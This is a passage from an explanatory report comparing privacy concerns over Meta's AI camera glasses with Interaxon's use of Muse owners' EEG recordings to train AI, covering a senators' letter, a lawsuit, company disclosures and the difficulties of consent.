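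The senators wrote that training AI on intimate imagery is "itself an invasion of privacy" when the people shown haven't consented. They also objected that keeping images for training gives others more time to access or misuse them. They asked Meta which images it uses for training, what safeguards it has, and whether people can have their data deleted.

Two of these arguments apply directly to Muse. If unauthorised training is itself an invasion of privacy, it injures a customer even if no one leaks her recordings or uses them against her. The current FTC may be reluctant to recognise this kind of injury. The argument about retention applies to Interaxon's archive, because a company has more reason to keep recordings once it can train on them.

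The cases differ in other ways:

| | Meta's glasses | Interaxon's Muse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data used for training | Images processed by the glasses' AI features | About 50,000 hours of EEG |
| What the company disclosed | That it may keep images and use them to train AI | Nothing about AI training in its privacy policy until Science asked |
| Whose data it is | Customers and bystanders | Customers |
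| People seeing the data | Contractors reportedly viewed intimate footage | No such reports |
| Known political and legal response | A letter from two senators and a lawsuit | None found on 6 December 2026 |

Meta had disclosed more about training than Interaxon, but the senators still weren't satisfied, partly because bystanders hadn't agreed to anything. Meta often has no practical way to ask bystanders for their consent. Interaxon doesn't have this excuse because it can contact its customers.

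However, the harm from the glasses is easier to see. Anyone can understand why people would object to strangers watching them undressed. An EEG trace means little to most people, and the privacy risk depends largely on what software can infer from it. This may partly explain why the glasses have attracted more political attention, though Meta is also a far larger company.

Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* describes the senators' letter as the start of an investigation, but two senators acting on their own can't force a company to answer. The senators gave Meta until 25 November to reply, according to Mangalam (2026) in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks from AI camera*. The coverage dates from October, so it doesn't show whether Meta met that deadline.

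Meta had already made some changes to the glasses. In August it announced an update to stop them recording when the wearer covers the light that warns bystanders (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). The update addresses secret filming but not what Meta may do with the images afterwards. Even without legal force, a similar letter to Interaxon could usefully ask whether the 50,000 hours were the only recordings used, when the training took place, and whether customers can keep their recordings out of future models.

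Cole reports that more than 70 people have also sued Meta over the exposure of their intimate images to data labellers. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes what appears to be the same case, in which customers allege that Meta secretly stored their private videos to train AI. The plaintiffs have since added claims on behalf of bystanders.

Muse owners would find it harder to bring a similar case. They have no reports of strangers viewing their recordings, and Interaxon removed names before training. An individual owner might also struggle to show that the company used her data, because it trained on only a small part of its archive. Interaxon's training records might show whether it did, but she would probably need a court order to get them.
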